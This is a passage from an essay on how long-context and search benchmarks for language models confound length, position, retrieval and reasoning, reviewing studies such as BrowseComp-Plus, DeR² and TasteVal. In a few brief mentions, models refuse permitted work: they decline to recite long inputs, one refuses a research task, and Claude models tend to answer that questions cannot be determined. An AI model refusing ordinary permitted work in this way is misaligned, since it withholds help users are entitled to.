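| Mistral, MMLU | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 | −10.1 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 | −9.8 |

Accuracy fell in every case. The masked filler could not distract the models, so distance by itself must lower accuracy. Blank space before the evidence also lowered accuracy, although the distance had not changed. The phrase "context length alone" in the paper's title therefore covers at least two effects, one of distance and one of the amount of input.

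The effect also depends on the task. Llama's MMLU score fell by about 20 points regardless of the filler's type or position. Its score on variable sums fell by 20 points when the evidence stayed next to the question and by 85 when essays separated them. Variable sums require the model to pick out the right three of 50 values to add, which may be why distance and distraction lowered the score so much more on that task.

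The exact figures are less certain than the pattern, because the researchers ran each experiment once and some results change irregularly with input length. With masked filler, for example, Llama's loss on variable sums was 70 points at 26,250 tokens but 50 at 30,000.

### Copying the evidence first

If long inputs reduce accuracy even when a model can copy the evidence, then copying that evidence into a short prompt should help. Du and colleagues had the model first recite the relevant material, then solve the problem in a new prompt that contained only the recited text and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays, Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 35.5% to 66.7%.

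Only part of that gain came from shortening the input, since the method also raised Mistral's accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no filler. Going over the problem twice may itself help. A fairer measure is how much accuracy each method loses as filler grows. Between no filler and 26,250 tokens, Mistral lost 35.1 points when answering directly and 9.5 with the two-step method, so the method removed almost three-quarters of the loss. The remaining loss is about as large as the decline in Mistral's exact copying at 30,000 tokens (10.7 points), as one would expect if failed copying were now its main cause.

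The researchers also tried the method with OpenAI's GPT-4o on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a set of artificial long-input tests. The gains were small, at most 4 points, and one task showed no gain at the longest input. At the shortest length, 4,000 tokens, GPT-4o improved by about 2 points on each task.

### What the copying check leaves open

These experiments are good evidence that a model can copy a passage without being able to use it, but weaker evidence that search played no part in the failures. The copying prompt named the sections to copy, whereas a model solving a problem has to find the relevant lines while working out the answer. A model could copy all 50 variables when told to and still choose the wrong three to add.

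The prompts also differed in that, for MMLU, the copying prompt let the model write out the problem and think before answering, while the prompt that measured accuracy required the number of the correct option at once. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) found in *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps* that models with nearly perfect scores on standard retrieval tests failed some other basic retrieval tasks, and that prompting them to reason through enough steps largely fixed this. Some of Llama's MMLU loss could therefore be a retrieval failure that appears only when the model can't reason before answering.

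It is also unclear how well the result applies to stronger models. Du and colleagues tested three commercial models with blank filler but did not check whether they could copy the input accurately, because these models sometimes refused to recite long inputs. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 answered every variable-sum problem correctly at every length. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o's scores fell by 7.0 points on GSM8K, 1.0 on MMLU and 3.1 on HumanEval. Gemini's fell by 3.9 points on MMLU and 1.8 on HumanEval, but rose by 6.2 on GSM8K.

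The results for Anthropic's Claude are best left aside. The paper lists the same four numbers for Claude on variable sums and on HumanEval, which looks like a copying mistake. It also reports that Claude lost 67.6 points on MMLU, which is very different from the other two models' losses. The model is named as Claude 3.7 in the text but Claude 3.5 in the table. The appendix has detailed results only for Llama and Mistral.

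### Moving the question

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide a partial check on newer models in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*. They tested nine models, including the latest flagship models of four Chinese developers at the time. They put a complete GSM8K problem in the middle or at the end of a long prompt and filled the rest with unrelated prose, other math problems with worked solutions, or other math problems without them.

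Length did little harm when the problem came at the end. Among solved problems, all nine models scored between 86% and 100% at 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. In a similar condition, Du and colleagues put blank space before the evidence, and Llama lost 7.1 points on GSM8K but far more on the other three tasks. Newer models may be less sensitive to length, but GSM8K may also be too easy to reveal that sensitivity.

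Moving the problem from the end to the middle made a large difference for some models and none for others. The table shows accuracy at 64,000 tokens for the five models tested with all three kinds of filler. The first number in each cell is for the end position and the second is for the middle. The researchers used slightly less filler for DeepSeek-V3.2, to leave room for its reasoning.

| Model | Unrelated prose | Solved problems | Unsolved problems |
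|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 90%, 58% | 94%, 0% | 92%, 4% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 98%, 100% | 96%, 8% | 98%, 4% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 86%, 72% | 90%, 56% | 82%, 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98%, 96% | 98%, 98% | 98%, 76% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98%, 96% | 98%, 92% | 96%, 60% |

MiMo-v2-Flash, a model from Xiaomi, fell from 96% to 8% between the two positions when the filler was solved problems, but did equally well in both when the filler was prose. Position and filler therefore interact, and testing with only one kind of filler would give a misleading picture of how much position matters for this model. Chroma also found no notable effect of position when it moved a simple needle to 11 different places.

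These models can probably still reason about a problem in the middle of the input, but they often seem to answer a different one. A model that reads a long list of math problems has to work out which one the user wants answered, and the last one is a natural guess. Zhang and colleagues found that 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. In one set of runs at 8,000 tokens, with the target placed among solved problems, every wrong answer Qwen gave for a problem in the middle matched the answer to the last filler problem.

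Two further tests at 8,000 tokens fit this explanation. Adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their end-position scores. Putting both copies in the middle, among unsolved problems, raised MiMo-v2-Flash from 22% to 70% and Kimi k2.5 from 40% to 92%. The repetition makes the problem stand out from the others around it. The researchers acknowledge that a second copy changes several things at once, and that interference from similar questions may describe the results better than sensitivity to position.

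The newer flagships were more robust, but only partly. In the middle of 64,000 tokens of solved problems, three of the four scored within 4 points of their end-position results, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell from 100% to 68%. Among unsolved problems, all four scored 18 to 54 points lower in the middle than at the end.

Each of these percentages comes from 50 problems, so a score near 50% could be off by about 14 points in either direction. The largest differences are much larger than that. When the researchers drew a new sample for MiMo-v2-Flash with the test problem in the middle of solved problems, the model scored 12% instead of 8%.

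Benchmarks rarely show such effects. Zhang and colleagues examined 11 popular long-context benchmarks and found none that controlled position, filler and length together for reasoning tasks. In benchmarks made from real documents, the position of the relevant passage depends on where its author put it.

### Different tasks on the same text

Another way to separate search from reasoning is to keep the text fixed and change the task. RULER does not do this. At 128,000 tokens, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 100% on RULER's task of tracking variables through a series of assignments, but 87.8% on its task of retrieving several values. The two tasks use different texts, and the retrieval text may be harder to search, so the scores don't show that tracking is easier than retrieval.

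Cao, Zou and Wang (2025), in *SYNC*, built a benchmark that sets tasks of increasing difficulty on the same text. Some texts describe networks of points joined by arrows. The tasks include listing the points that one point leads to, finding the shortest path between two points, and finding the longest path in the network. Other texts contain dictionaries between invented languages. In the single-hop task, the model translates a phrase using one dictionary. In the multi-hop task, no dictionary links the two languages directly, so the model has to translate through one or more other languages.

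Lengthening the dictionary texts from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 90.7% to 80.0% on single-hop translation, and from 80.7% to 27.3% on multi-hop. Some extra loss on multi-hop is expected because it has more steps that can fail. If each step succeeds independently at the single-hop rate, the multi-hop score at the shorter length is roughly equivalent to a chain of 2.2 translations. The same chain would succeed about 61% of the time at the longer length, but Gemini scored less than half of that. The added length must have harmed something that the single-hop task does not test, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

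The effect was not general. On the network texts, doubling the length lowered Gemini's shortest-path score only from 76.0% to 71.3%, although that task also needs several steps. GPT-4o's multi-hop score fell from 71.3% to 51.3%, closer to the 61% that the same calculation predicts. At 128,000 tokens, the four open models with more than 30 billion parameters all scored 0% on multi-hop translation and below 10% on single-hop. Cao and colleagues found that models often stopped following the prompt's instructions at that length.

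The biographies that Yang, Huang and colleagues wrote allow a similar comparison. Some of their tasks ask for facts about several people, and others ask the model to reason with such facts, for example by ranking people by age or calculating an age difference. Three of the 18 models they tested scored above 85% on the tasks that mainly require finding and understanding, but the best score on the reasoning tasks was 66.5%.

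That gap overstates the effect of long inputs, because models struggled with one of the reasoning tasks even in texts of 2,000 tokens. That task asks for two people whose ages differ by a given amount. Some models also did better at calculating age differences than at retrieving facts, even though the calculation requires retrieving the ages first. The researchers attribute this to numbers being easier to retrieve, since the calculation task needs only ages, while the retrieval task also asks for details such as hobbies. Retrieval accuracy is therefore an upper limit on reasoning accuracy only if both tasks require the same facts.

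### Searching after reasoning

In many tasks, unlike in the experiments so far, the model has to work out what to look for before it can look for it. *RecaLLM* (Whitecross and Rahimi, 2026) gave models a long list of keys and values. In the direct version, the prompt states the key and asks for its value. In the other version, the model has to solve a math problem to get the key.

Whitecross and Rahimi tested five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On lists of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found the right value 80.6% of the time when the prompt gave the key and 27.1% when the model had to calculate the key. The other models also did worse after a calculation, even though their accuracy on the math stayed high. The newest, Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, fell from 72.9% to 53.4%. Whitecross and Rahimi call this drop in accuracy being "lost in thought".

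A model might solve the problem but then lose track of the key. To rule this out, the researchers took cases where the model had calculated correctly, stopped it just as it began to look up the value, and inserted the correct key and the beginning of the matching line. The model only had to copy the rest. Llama succeeded 40.7% of the time, still about half its rate on the direct version.

Whitecross and Rahimi suggest that the text a model writes while reasoning distracts it. Their figures make this uncertain. Llama wrote about 1,260 more tokens in the math version than in the direct one, and its accuracy fell by two-thirds. ProLong, a model derived from Llama, wrote only about 90 more and lost 90% of its accuracy. R1-Distill-Llama wrote fewer tokens in the math version and still did much worse, partly because it attempted the lookup in only 41% of the cases where its calculation was correct.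 Placing unrelated text of the same length before the lookup would be a useful control. If accuracy fell as much, the cause would be the delay or the added length rather than the reasoning.

Reasoning can also help a model search, as Yu and colleagues found. When Cao and colleagues made two open models answer without reasoning, accuracy dropped substantially even on the retrieval tasks and fell close to zero on multi-hop translation. Reasoning probably helps when the model notes down facts as it finds them, because this brings them closer to the answer. It may hurt when the model does a long calculation before searching, because this can put more text between the model and the facts it needs.

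### Correcting a score for ability on short texts

Most users of a benchmark see only its scores and cannot rearrange its prompts. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, offer a correction that needs only scores at several lengths. A model may do well on long texts because it copes with length or because it is good at the task in general. Their measure, LongScore, compares each model with itself. They first average its scores on short texts:

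Base ability = (score at 2,000 tokens + score at 4,000 + score at 6,000) / 3

LongScore is then the relative change at a longer length:

LongScore = (score at that length − base ability) / base ability

Suppose one model scores 80 on short texts and 60 at 128,000 tokens, while another scores 50 and 45. The first scores higher at 128,000 tokens, but its LongScore is −25%, compared with −10% for the second.

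The correction changed the order of the four models in the main comparison. The third column is an average over lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Base ability | Average score on longer texts | Average LongScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.7 (first) | −31.1% (fourth) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 39.8 (second) | −30.6% (third) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 | 36.3 (third) | −17.4% (first) |
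| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.7 | 20.4 (fourth) | −28.8% (second) |

The uncorrected ranking is the same as the ranking by base ability, so it does not show which models handle long inputs best. On RULER, the correction also moved Yi-34B ahead of Llama 3.1 70B into first place and LWM-7B ahead of Phi-3-medium into third. Subtracting base ability without dividing by it gives the same order in both comparisons, so these rankings do not depend on the choice between ratios and differences, which can determine whether an interaction appears.

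The benchmark also discards questions that a model can answer without the text, which works like a closed-book condition, and tests the same number of items at each length. In LongBench, an older benchmark, items are spread unevenly across lengths, and Yang, Jin and colleagues found that a model's average mostly reflects its performance at the most common length. For one of LongBench's summarization tasks, the most common length was under 4,000 tokens, so the average was a poor measure of performance on long texts.

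LongScore's creators warn that it becomes unstable when base ability is low. It can also overrate weak models on multiple-choice items, because a model that guesses will be right equally often at any length. The researchers used a separate technique to extend the two Qwen models from their original limit of 32,000 tokens to 128,000, so part of these models' decline may come from the extension. A better LongScore also does not make a model the better choice for long documents, since Qwen2.5-14B still answered more questions correctly than Llama-3.1-8B despite its worse LongScore.

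### Causes that change together

LongScore measures how much a model's performance drops on longer texts, but it doesn't show why. Neither does a simpler comparison by Chroma, which used 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. Each model answered the questions once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did much better with the short version. The gap was widest for Claude models, largely because they tended to respond that the answer could not be determined.

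Chroma attributes the gap to the extra work of finding the relevant parts. But cutting 113,000 tokens to 300 also shortens the input, brings the evidence closer to the question and removes similar passages that could mislead the model. The experiments with blank and masked filler suggest that some of the gap would remain even if search were perfect. Cutting the history may also reduce the number of separate texts the model must handle. *More Documents, Same Length* (2025) varied the number of documents while holding the total length and the position of the evidence constant. More documents lowered performance by up to 20% for most models, though Qwen2's stayed steady.

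Length, position, search and reasoning are separate causes of failure, since experimenters can change one and see an effect while holding others fixed. But the size of each effect depends on the other factors, so no single adjustment for length would correct a benchmark score. Moving a problem to the middle of the input did not lower MiMo-v2-Flash's score when the surrounding text was prose, but lowered it by 88 points when the surrounding text was solved problems. Doubling the length of the text lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by five times as many points on multi-hop translation as on single-hop. Du and colleagues conclude that testers should evaluate long-context ability as a whole and also separate the ways it fails.

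In the advertising example, replacing the 73-page report with two short extracts changes several of these causes at once. To estimate the effect of search more cleanly, a tester could keep all 73 pages in the prompt and mark the two figures in place. Comparing this run with the original would show how much the model gains from knowing where to look, and comparing it with the run on extracts would show how much the remaining pages still lower the model's score.

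## Experiments that replace one part of the system

Marking the two figures in place works only when the whole text fits in the prompt. When a model has to search a large collection, a tester can replace one part of the system and keep the rest. Changing the search engine but not the model shows how much the score depends on the engine. Gold-evidence and closed-book runs remove the engine.

The live web is poorly suited to such comparisons because pages appear and disappear, and commercial search engines do not disclose how they rank results. A second run can therefore differ from the first for reasons nobody can identify.

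### One set of questions, two search engines

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a fixed document collection for BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are short but hard to find on the web. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and had it look for pages that support every clue. Student annotators then checked whether the pages were enough to answer the question and searched for more if they were not. This left 830 questions. To make the search difficult, the researchers added pages that Google returned for simplified parts of the questions. The final collection has 100,195 documents, including about six per question that contain necessary evidence.

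The researchers then paired several models with different search engines. BM25, a long-established method, ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the strongest engine they tested, converts queries and documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so it can match texts that use different words. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. A revised version of the paper (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) added closed-book runs. For some of the models, the table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. Only two models had a gold-evidence run.

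| Model | Closed-book | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.86 | 14.58 | 35.42 | 93.49 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 | 3.49 | 10.36 | 83.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.47 | 19.04 | 28.67 | |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.42 | 15.54 | 36.14 | |
| o3 | 19.52 | 49.28 | 63.49 | |
| GPT-5 | 26.18 | 55.90 | 70.12 | |

GPT-4.1's score more than doubled with the better engine and rose to 93.49% with gold evidence. The original 14.58% was therefore a poor measure of how well GPT-4.1 reasons about documents.

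Gold evidence also narrows GPT-4.1's lead over Qwen3-32B, from 25 points when both use the stronger engine to 10 when both get gold evidence. Some of the remaining gap comes from Qwen3-32B's input limit rather than its reasoning, because the gold evidence for 50 questions was too long to fit. It answered about 88.6% of the other 780 correctly. The lead shrinks partly because scores near 100% leave little room for a gap. Even with gold evidence, Qwen3-32B failed 2.6 times as many questions as GPT-4.1.

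The wide gap in the search runs probably comes from how the two models used the engine. GPT-4.1 searched almost nine times per question, while Qwen3-32B searched less than once on average, although the prompt included an instruction to use the tool. Using the same engine therefore does not give the models the same retrieval, because the content and number of searches depend on the model.

The results for GPT-5 show how much those decisions matter. When Chen and colleagues gave BM25 the full text of each question as a query, its first 100 results contained 4.7% of the necessary documents. When GPT-5 wrote its own queries for the same engine, it received at most about 116 documents per question (23 searches with five results each), and these contained 61.7% of the necessary ones. Most of that difference must come from better queries, which GPT-5 could refine as it learned more.

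Reasoning effort also affects retrieval. Raising the reasoning setting of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B from low to high increased searches per question from about 2 to 24 and accuracy from 13.37% to 34.58% with the stronger engine. A tester who counts everything before the documents arrive as retrieval is therefore counting some of the model's reasoning as retrieval.

### A ranking that depends on the engine

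Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Claude Opus 4 by 3.5 points when both search with BM25, but loses by 7.5 points when both use the stronger search engine. The switch also moves Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to last in a group of five models that includes GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With 830 questions, chance might explain the 3.5-point lead, but it can hardly explain why the stronger engine added 20.6 points to Opus 4's score and only 9.6 to Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

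Gemini's lead with BM25 may have come from recall rather than search. Without documents, it answered 7.47% of the questions correctly, 5 points more than Opus 4. BM25 narrowed that gap, adding 13.1 points to Opus 4's score and 11.6 to Gemini's. With the stronger engine, Gemini made about six searches per question, compared with ten for Opus 4, so it had fewer chances to benefit from the better results. A benchmark that used only BM25 would have ranked Gemini as the better search agent.

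Memory matters even more for GPT-5 and o3, which Chen and colleagues suggest may have been trained on BrowseComp. If, with search available, GPT-5 still correctly answered every question it knew from memory, those questions account for 26 of its 70 points. Memory could also help less visibly, since a model that partly remembers an answer can search for it directly.

### Improving an engine without replacing it

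GPT-5 gained 14 points when Chen and colleagues replaced BM25 with an engine that matches by meaning. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) reports a similar gain with BM25 still in place, so a gain of that size doesn't necessarily show the value of matching by meaning. Hsu and colleagues' agent, also with GPT-5, scored 74.6%, compared with 58.3% for Chen and colleagues' BM25 run and 73.0% for their run with the stronger engine. The last two figures are 2 to 3 points higher than in the table because Hsu and colleagues graded the same answers with a different AI judge.

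Hsu and colleagues made three changes at once: they adjusted BM25's settings for long documents, stored up to 1,000 results per search instead of returning five, and gave the model separate tools for browsing the results and opening a document. In a separate test, the adjusted settings raised accuracy by 18.0% over the default ones. These results do not show that BM25 is as good as the stronger engine, because they did not give that engine the same improvements. But the original comparison was between two particular set-ups, and part of the 14-point difference may reflect BM25's poor settings.

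Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, removed the search engine and had the model look through the files with command-line tools such as `grep`, which finds lines that contain a given piece of text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 80.0% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly this way, compared with 69.0% when it searched with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. It got 176 questions right that the search-engine version had missed. For 59 of those, the search-engine version had retrieved every document that annotators had marked as containing the answer.

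Li and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to inspecting documents more closely, rather than finding more of them. That is plausible, but the benchmark's standard search tool returns only the first 512 tokens of each document, so an agent that found a document may have seen only its opening. Chen and colleagues had already found that adding a tool for opening whole documents raised GPT-4.1's score from 35.42% to 43.61%. The command-line version also ran in Claude Code, a more elaborate harness, so the comparison changed more than the search method.

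A test of GPT-5.4 nano on 100 questions used a much simpler harness. The command-line version retrieved an average of 28.0% of the documents containing the answers and answered 73% of the questions correctly, while the search-engine version retrieved 56.7% but answered only 45% correctly. Testers often count retrieved documents to measure retrieval separately from the answer, but here that count would have favored the system that answered far fewer questions correctly.

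Scores on BrowseComp-Plus have since come close to the maximum. In May 2026, Hsu and colleagues reported 83.1% for GPT-5.5 with BM25. In November, *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.94% for GPT-5.4 in its own harness. That is slightly higher than GPT-4.1's score with gold evidence, though the two scores come from different judges. The same model scored 84.70% and 91.45% in two other harnesses that searched the same index of passages. CORE's harness uses a second model to reorder the results and pick out short extracts, so some of its advantage comes from better search.

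Two related tests with much larger collections leave more room for improvement. GPT-5.4 with CORE scored 51.29% on 232 questions about 6 million Wikipedia articles and 68.42% on 57 BrowseComp-Plus questions that testers had matched to a collection of 553 million web documents. The tests use different questions, so these scores do not isolate the effect of a larger collection.

### What gold evidence removes

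GPT-4.1 scores 58 points higher with gold evidence than with the stronger search engine. Chen and colleagues claim too much when they present the gold-evidence result as what agents could achieve with a perfect search engine, and one of their own examples shows why.

The task is to find the title of a publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. One of its three authors was an assistant professor in West Bengal, and another holds a PhD. Someone searching for it has to choose a clue to start from, think of candidates and rule out the wrong ones. The gold evidence is an article about the science of bread and web profiles of two of its authors. Only one of these three documents is a publication, so a model given all three could probably name it without using most of the clues.

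Even with a perfect search engine, the model would have to choose the right queries. Supplying gold evidence removes that planning as well as the search. It also removes distractors and shortens the input, as in Chroma's comparison of full and shortened chat histories, so the 58 points are not the effect of search alone.

The 93.49% also applies only to questions for which annotators could confirm that the documents were sufficient. Questions with scattered or ambiguous evidence were therefore more likely to be excluded.

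### Restoring the difficulties in stages

A tester can learn more by going from gold evidence back to the full task in steps. DeR², a benchmark from ByteDance and the research community M-A-P, does this with questions that doctoral students wrote from theoretical papers published between 2023 and 2025. In *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models on the same questions in four conditions. The "concepts" are the theorems, formulas and other ideas that the annotators considered necessary for the answer.

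| What the model receives with the question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.9% |
| Relevant documents and distractors on similar topics | 51.2% |
| Relevant documents only | 62.9% |
| A list of the necessary concepts, without documents | 75.4% |

Removing the concepts lowers the score by 19.5 points, which Ying and colleagues call knowledge loss. Adding distractors to the relevant documents lowers the score by 11.7 points, which they call noise-induced loss. They define "retrieval loss" in two ways. In one place it is the drop from replacing the concepts with the relevant documents (12.5 points). Elsewhere, including in the table of results, it is the drop from replacing the concepts with the full set of documents (24.2 points), which includes the noise-induced loss. Comparing retrieval losses requires knowing which definition applies.

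Failure to retrieve can't fully explain the larger figure. A model that retrieved nothing from the documents should do about as well as one given no documents, which would put its loss at 19.5 points. The average loss is 24.2, so the documents must have done some harm. Twelve of the 14 models scored lower with the full set than with no documents, and only GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash scored higher. Ying and colleagues suggest that the documents cause models to abandon a workable line of reasoning without finding a better one.

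Distractors also change the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro beats Gemini 3 Flash by 3.5 points when given only the relevant documents, but loses by 12.3 points when distractors are present.

The models in the main experiment averaged 55.9% without any documents or concepts, even though the annotators had tried to exclude questions that models could answer from memory. They kept a question only if a model such as DeepSeek-R1, with no internet access, failed it three times without the concepts, and both succeeded and failed at least once in three attempts with them.

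Some questions may have passed the test by luck. A model that can answer a question 40% of the time will fail it three times in a row about 22% of the time. But reviewers repeated the test, and the chance of six failures in a row is about 5%, so luck is unlikely to be the main reason. The newer models may know more, or may have trained on the source papers. The grading may also have become more lenient, since another AI model graded the main experiment.

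The high closed-book score makes the losses hard to interpret. A model that can answer a question without documents loses nothing when it fails to retrieve them, so its retrieval loss understates how badly it retrieves. The annotators also selected questions on which the concepts had helped another model, which partly accounts for the size of the gap. Testing each model only on questions it has repeatedly failed without documents would address the first problem.

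Ying and colleagues also had an AI model compare the concepts in five models' reasoning with the annotators' lists. The five models used about 28% of the listed concepts whether they had no documents, the relevant documents or the full set. Their accuracy in those conditions was 55.2%, 61.7% and 48.8%, respectively. When the prompt included the list of concepts, they used 69% of them.

If relevant documents had helped by supplying the missing concepts, the first two percentages should differ. Either the documents helped in some other way, or the comparison of concepts was too crude to detect the difference. The result does support the view that giving the model the concepts does more than remove the need to search. A list of exactly the ideas needed also reveals which approach to take, which is part of the reasoning the model is supposed to do itself.

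Some models could not take the full set of documents, so the researchers cut long texts to 30,000 characters by default, keeping the first and last 15,000 and replacing the middle with a short notice. Annotators had confirmed before the cut that the relevant documents contained the concepts, but the paper's main text does not report checking whether the concepts were still there afterward. The cut could easily have removed a proof or definition from the middle of a long paper.

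It is unclear from the description whether the limit applied to each document or to the combined set. A limit on each document may have removed evidence from both document conditions, which would inflate the gap between them and the concepts condition. A limit on the combined set could also have cut relevant passages when distractors were added, and the effect of losing that text would then look like an effect of distraction.

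GPT-5.2's results suggest that the second possibility isn't the full explanation. Missing evidence should have lowered its score too, but the score only fell from 71.4% with relevant documents to 71.1% with distractors added. However, GPT-5.2 scored 65.8% with no documents, so it may not have needed much of the missing evidence. Searching the shortened texts for the concepts and rerunning the models that can take the full documents could settle this.

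### Asking for the supporting lines

Comparing conditions gives average losses but does not show whether a model used the evidence on a particular question. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) had models return the line numbers that support each answer. It reports one score for the answer alone and a stricter one that requires both the answer and the lines to be correct.

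One of their tests uses 50 questions from MultiHop-RAG, each requiring two to four facts from different news articles. In one condition, the model searches 609 articles. In the other, it receives every article that contains a necessary fact, plus 20 distractors. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the search returned ten passages and the prompt asked for supporting lines.

| Model | Search of the full collection | Necessary articles and 20 distractors |
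|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 82 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44 | 78 |

This keeps more of the original task than BrowseComp-Plus's gold-evidence run, because the model still has to find the facts in about 241,000 characters of text. But Banerjee and colleagues warn that the two conditions draw on different pools of articles. The second always includes the necessary articles and excludes most of the others, so the gap of 26 to 34 points includes the added difficulty of searching a larger pool.

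The search results help explain the gap. The ten passages contained *some* of the necessary facts for 82% of the questions, but *all* of them for only 19%. A benchmark that counts a search as successful when it finds anything relevant would greatly overstate how well this engine works for questions that combine several facts.

The share of correct answers can exceed 19%, though. GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly, so on at least 41% it was right without having all the facts that annotators had marked. It may have guessed, remembered the news, or needed fewer facts than the annotators thought. These answers would not count under the stricter score, because the model cannot cite a line it never received.

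A second test, on questions about research papers, uses the same 11 papers in both conditions. The model receives either all the papers or the three paragraphs the search ranks highest. On answerable questions, all five commercial models scored higher with the full papers, by 5 to 13 points on a 100-point scale. These gaps are smaller than in the news test, but the questions also differ, so using the same documents in both conditions may not be the reason. With only 38 answerable questions, a gap of 5 points is about two questions.

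The same test shows that a model can earn a point because its search failed. The full pilot had 50 questions, and for 12 of them the correct response was that the papers do not contain the answer. Models often gave that response when the search missed the relevant paragraphs. They gave it on 24% to 40% of the answerable questions, compared with 13% to 18% when they had the full papers. Giving it lost them points on those questions but gained them points on the unanswerable ones, and the two conditions had nearly equal overall scores.

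Asking a model to cite supporting lines can change the result those lines are meant to explain. On the news questions, Sonnet 4.5 was given the necessary articles and answered 68% correctly when asked only for an answer, and 82% when also asked for supporting lines. In very long books with a hidden sentence, the request raised the Sonnet and Gemini models' scores by 9 to 19 points at most lengths from 300,000 to 900,000 characters, but did not help GPT-OSS-120B. Having to cite lines probably makes some models search more carefully. Adding this requirement to a benchmark therefore changes the test and may make it easier for some models.

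A missing citation also doesn't necessarily mean that retrieval failed. In a version with two relevant lines, Sonnet 4.5 cited the line giving a fact about a character 64.6% of the time, but cited the line that agrees with general knowledge only 21.4% of the time. A model that learned the general fact in training doesn't need to look for the second line, but Banerjee and colleagues treat the lower rate as a failure to retrieve it.

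They also ran a version in which the second line contradicts general knowledge, so memory no longer helps. The accuracy of the open model GLM-5.2 fell only from 79% to 72%, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 28% to 8%. Sonnet 4.5's accuracy also fell sharply, as one would expect if it had been relying on memory.

### Giving every model the same assistant

To replace a part of the system with gold evidence, the tester must know that part's ideal output. In open-ended research, nobody knows the best experiment in advance. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) handles this by giving every model the same capable but imperfect assistant.

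TasteVal tests how well a model chooses experiments and whether it draws the right conclusions from the results. Benchmarks of AI research usually mix this with programming, because the model has to write and debug the code for its own experiments. In TasteVal, the model under test only describes each experiment in words, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code and reports the results. The model then decides what to try next. The 24 human experts who provided the comparison scores worked through the same agent.

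The eight tasks include selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The main measure compares how much chip time the best human attempt and the model needed to reach the same result:

Compute multiplier = expert's chip time / model's chip time

If the expert took 40 hours and the model matched the expert's final result after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused to attempt one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treat that as missing data, since a refusal provides little evidence about the model's ability to choose experiments. Many end-to-end benchmarks would score the refusal as a failure.

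Separating the roles could create a new confound, because a model might have good ideas but describe them badly, or might need to see the code to understand a result. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by having Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the coding agent. The ratio is 1.05, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.67. This gives no sign that dividing the work matters much, but a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. When working alone, Opus 4.8 also did about three times as many training runs and scored its work half as often.

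This check does not show how much programming skill distorts other benchmarks. Opus 4.8 was both the model under test and the coding agent, so programming ability was nearly the same in both versions. Separating the two roles should matter most for a model that programs much better or worse than Opus 4.8. Running such models both alone and with the fixed agent, then comparing the two rankings, would show how much the agent changes the result.

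The multiplier also partly measures the fixed agent. When a description leaves out details, the agent has to fill them in, so the score may partly reflect the agent's own judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn state that a different coding agent could change both the multipliers and their trend over time.

They also tested the effect of the scoring function, which gives a model feedback on each attempt. In four of the tasks, they withheld the validation data and scores and did not reveal how they would judge the final result. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts had access to the scoring function, so the lower figures probably understate how the models would compare with people under the same conditions.

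## Tests that separate following instructions from solving the task

Researchers can remove programming from a test of research judgment by providing a fixed coding agent, and they can remove search by providing the gold evidence. They can't remove instruction following this way, because every test has to tell the model what to do. But they can change the instructions, or grade the same replies under different rules, and see how much the score changes.

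A strict scorer rejects a correct answer in the wrong form, as in the advertising example, while a scorer that checks only for valid JSON containing a decimal would accept `{"ratio": 0.9}` from a model that never opened the report.

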